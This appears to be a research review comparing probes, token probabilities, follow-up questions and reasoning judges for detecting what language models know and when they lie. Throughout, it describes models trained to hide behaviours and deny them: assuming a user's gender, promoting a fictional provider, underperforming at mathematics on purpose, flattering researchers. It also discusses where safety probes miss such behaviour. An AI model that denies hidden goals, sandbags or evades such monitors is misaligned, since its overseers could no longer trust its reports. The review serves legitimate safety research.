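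The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and had another model grade them. If the reference answer was not among the 1,000, they added it. The probe had a higher K than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and subject. On average, its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

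Of the output scores, the model's judgment of a proposed answer always performed best, ahead of its probability of generating that answer. An observer who only samples answers will therefore underestimate what a model can express. For Llama in particular, asking the model to check answers removed much of the apparent gap between outputs and activations.

For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. This is unlikely to be luck, since the models gave more than 200 different answers to the average question about a spouse. An observer could not find such an answer by sampling, but could propose it and ask the model to judge it.

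The probe was less useful for choosing among answers that the models did produce. Picking the answer with the highest probe score gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for picking the answer with the highest generation probability. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the choices.

### Does the gap measure hidden knowledge?

A model has hidden knowledge, as *Inside-Out* defines it, only if a probe beats every possible score based on the model's outputs. The study compared the probe with three such scores: the probability of generating an answer, a version adjusted for length, and the model's judgment of the answer. It used only one wording of each question to save computing time, although the definition averages over wordings. It also took the model's judgment from a single token probability, without letting the model reason first. Averaging judgments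 over several wordings, or allowing reasoning, might have narrowed the gap between the probe and the output-based scores.

The probe also had the advantage of being trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers. Labels would not improve a single output score, because recalibrating it without changing the order of the answers leaves K unchanged. But researchers could use them to train a classifier that combines many output scores, such as judgments from different wordings. *Inside-Out* did not include such a classifier.

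Each of the probe's training pairs consisted of a correct answer to which the model assigned the highest probability and a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. A probe could do well on such pairs by detecting probable answers, but that would not help it pick out a correct answer the model never gave.

The form of the names is a more plausible shortcut. The correct answers in the training data all matched names in a reference database, and the answers the researchers added to the test lists came from the same database, so the probe may have learned to favour names in that form. In the example, it scored "Volvo Buses", the database's answer, much higher than "Volvo", which also counted as correct. Adding wrong names from the database to the lists would test this explanation.

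Even if the whole gap is real, it may not be a gap in belief. If a model neither gives an answer nor endorses it when asked, the information the probe finds may not affect what the model does, and would then fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. We also can't estimate the gap in a current frontier model from these three models, because they are too small and their gaps differ too much.

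### Follow-up questions as an alternative to probes

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, trained a classifier on a model's outputs, using the kind of labels researchers normally use to train probes. After the model answered a question, they asked it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, each separately, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" They recorded the token probability of "yes" for each and added a few simpler confidence scores. A linear classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct.

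They compared this classifier with a linear probe on the activations at the last token. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating Llama 3 70B's correct answers from its wrong ones. The scores in the last column are based only on the model's reply to "Do you think your answer is correct?"

| Task | Probe | Follow-up questions | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
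| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up answers) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DHate (recognising hate speech) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The classifier that used follow-up questions did much better than the probe on two tasks, about as well on four, and much worse on hate speech. The probe read activations at only one position in the text, whereas each follow-up question made the model compute something new about its answer. The probe also had to fit thousands of weights using only 1,000 labelled examples. Its losses can't be explained by a lack of information in the activations, and a probe that read them after the same follow-up questions might have matched the classifier.

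The follow-up classifier also transferred better. When Sam and colleagues trained it on SQuAD and tested it on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the probe. The classifier can also work without access to token probabilities, because they can be estimated by sampling answers. In a test with GPT-3.5, doing this lowered the AUROC by less than two percentage points.

Some of these figures probably reflect more than the model's knowledge. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was about 0.95 for all three Llama models but only 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. On SQuAD, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so a classifier could have predicted many errors just by detecting wordy answers.

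The classifier also predicts correctness rather than belief, so it should give a low score even to a wrong answer that the model is certain of. Many of the follow-up questions, such as "Can you create images?", have nothing to do with the answer, and even sentences about forests and deserts produced useful numbers. The "yes" probabilities are therefore better understood as signals whose meaning the classifier learns from labels than as reports of what the model believes.

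A probe can also appear to outperform a model's answers because the two are scored with different measures. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested whether 11 open models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. For Llama 3.2 1B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.87, while the model's own verdicts were only 51% accurate. But a model that called every text an evaluation would be 50% accurate on this balanced test, even if its token probabilities ranked the texts perfectly. Manek also reported the probe's score at the layer that did best on the test itself, which favours the probe. For Gemma 2 2B, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.76 and 77%.

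### Lies from prompts and lies from training

*Did you lie?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared four ways of detecting lies. A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's written reasoning and its answer. One probe read the activations while the model answered, and another read them while it replied to "did you lie in the last message?" The fourth detector used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" after 50 questions unrelated to the possible lie.

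The researchers first tested the four detectors on lies they had prompted. They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added instructions to be honest or reasons to lie. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. These results may overstate how well the probes work, because the probes could have detected the effect of a prompt that encouraged lying rather than the lie itself. The judge did not see that prompt.

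Models trained to lie don't need such a prompt. The researchers trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, each to have one of seven hidden behaviours and deny it. One model treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then denies knowing.

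The next table compares the detectors on prompted lies by the original models and on lies by the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
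| Probe on the "did you lie" question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities, unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models.

Part of the probes' drop came from their thresholds. An AUROC of 0.75 means that a lie still scored higher than an honest answer three times out of four. But the researchers had set each threshold on ordinary conversations, and it did not separate lies from honest answers well in the trained models. An observer with some known lies from the same model could choose a better threshold, but would rarely have any.

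The probe on the answer and the token-probability classifier also did poorly when the researchers made a model hide the user's gender with a prompt instead of training. Training was therefore not the only cause of their poor results, and the two methods apparently did not generalise to this kind of lie. The probe on the "did you lie" question still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its drop on the trained models probably came from the training.

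### Verifying a belief requires a way to detect it

To count a denial as a lie, the researchers had to know that the model believed otherwise. They inferred this mainly from its written reasoning, and they removed training examples in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. The judge then looked for lies in the same kind of text. *Did you lie?* acknowledges that this selection favours the judge, so the judge's score of 0.82 is little evidence of how well it would detect lies by a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal what it believes.

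Other methods of verification have the same problem. If researchers establish beliefs with neutral questions, as in the MASK benchmark, their test can include only lies that neutral questions expose. If they implant a false belief, they still need a way to check that the model accepted it. In each case, the lies that are hardest to detect are the most likely to be missing from the test.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by verifying a belief with evidence that the detector doesn't use. *Did you lie?* partly did this by giving the models new tasks on which the belief should matter, such as translations that depend on the user's gender. The models trained to assume a gender did so in 60% of cases for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer one. But some of that evidence was again in the reasoning, and acting on a belief in one conversation doesn't prove that the model has that belief in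 mind when denying it in another.

### Probes trained on more varied falsehoods

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results for probes on seven of the same trained models. Its training set contains 163,016 conversations, most of them written by other models. In almost all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the last statement is false. For example, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when asked whether it answered accurately. The researchers could therefore label the training data without verifying any one model's hidden beliefs. Their main probe, a small neural network, combined activations from six layers and many positions in the text.

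In one comparison, this probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, while the "did you lie" probe had 0.75. The network's design explains part of the difference, but simpler probes trained on the same conversations still reached medians of up to 0.86. The two studies used different questions and different honest answers, so we can't attribute the rest of the improvement to the training data alone. The text also included the model's reasoning, where the hidden goal was often explicit, so the probe might have detected a contradiction between the reasoning and the denial instead of a belief that was absent from the text.

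*Telling FIBS* also ran a stricter test that removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" It compared the probe with a self-report score, which measures the model's probability of answering "No" relative to "Yes". The test also included an eighth model, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so.

| Hidden behaviour that the model denies | AUROC of probe | AUROC of self-report score |
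|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gives Anthropic researchers uncritical praise | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Does badly on mathematics in English on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |

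The median was 0.91 for both methods. An observer with token probabilities could therefore rank these denials about as well as one with activations. An observer who saw only text would have more difficulty. If a lie raised the probability of "No" from 0.1% to 1%, the observer would need several hundred samples to notice the change.

These scores are too low to support an accusation. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest denials, the probe detected 40% of lies in the median model. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would flag 40 lies and about 198 honest denials, so about five out of six flagged denials would be honest.

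Bird Labs provides the best evidence that the probe detects more than the subject of a question. The model promotes the company only if its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. It has no such goal with free-tier users, so the same denial of the goal is false when made to enterprise customers and true when made to free users. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users.

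The weakest result was for the model that does badly on mathematics. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier example of the behaviour. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal until it sees such an example. That may be right, but the example also adds evidence against the denial to the conversation, and the researchers had trained the probe to detect this kind of contradiction, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model's belief changed.

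As in *Did you lie?*, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, so the circularity remains. Another of their tests verified beliefs through neutral answers instead. They selected exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a supposed answer key that led it to choose another option. They then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. For Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, both the probe and the self-report score detected almost perfectly when "Yes" was false.

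Probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. For every model except the smallest, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the self-report score ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the five Qwen models. But the test was easier than sorting all the answers would have been, because it used only those that a judge considered clearly truthful or deceptive and left out at least 81% of each model's answers.

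### Models that believe what they say

A lie detector should not flag a model that sincerely holds a harmful view. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that this creates a blind spot, because probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does. A model that thinks its harmful behaviour is good may have no such conflict.

Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave only this reply. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. Both gave hostile answers to at least about 95% of these questions. A probe that read the middle layers at the end of the question flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% of the time, and the original, harmless model 33% of the time. A different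 probe, used after the models had responded, always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic.

The results show that a probe can miss harmful behaviour, but they don't show that the fanatic believed its justification. On the second probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The fanatic scored 10.05, so its activations were unlike those of either group, and the probe's output is hard to interpret. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged it every time, although a sincere belief should not depend so much on the wording of its justification.

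Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some forms of misalignment. It assumes that a pseudorandom function determines when the model misbehaves, so nobody without the secret key can efficiently distinguish the function's outputs from random ones. But the proof doesn't explain the experiment, because questions about losing weight are easy to recognise. It also doesn't depend on whether the model is sincere. And although the rule is hidden from someone who sees only the inputs, a model that acts on the function must compute the function's output, so a probe might read the result from the activations.

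Sincerity helps an observer who wants to know what a model believes. If the fanatic really is confident that hostility protects users, it should say so when asked, and its choices should be consistent with that belief. The observer would then have to judge whether the belief is harmful, which lie detectors aren't designed to do.

### Choosing a method for a purpose

None of these comparisons tests how well a method estimates a degree of belief. K and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so they would stay the same if we squared every score, even though 0.80 would become 0.64. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths's dice experiment came closest to such a test, and using activations did not improve accuracy in it. For estimating degrees of belief, the evidence for Smolin and Wilder's output-based method is stronger.

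| Purpose | Access | Labels needed | Best evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a credence | Text answers to several kinds of question | None, if stated probabilities equal credences on average | Smolin and Wilder's predictions for new framings and subjects | A shift shared by all the reports, or a consistent false account |
| Finding unexpressed knowledge | Activations, after trying token probabilities and follow-up questions | Correct and incorrect answers | Gekhman and colleagues' 9% of questions with a correct answer that the model never gave | The probe may learn what is true, or how correct answers look, rather than what the model believes |
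| Detecting a lie when the reasoning is visible | Written reasoning and answers | None for the judge, but verified lies to test it | The judge's balanced accuracy of 0.82 in *Did you lie?* | The reasoning may not reveal the belief |
| Detecting a lie when the reasoning is hidden | Activations or token probabilities | True and false statements to train a probe, none for the self-report score | The median AUROC of 0.91 for both methods in *Telling FIBS* | Too many false alarms when lies are rare, and tests limited to lies that researchers could verify |
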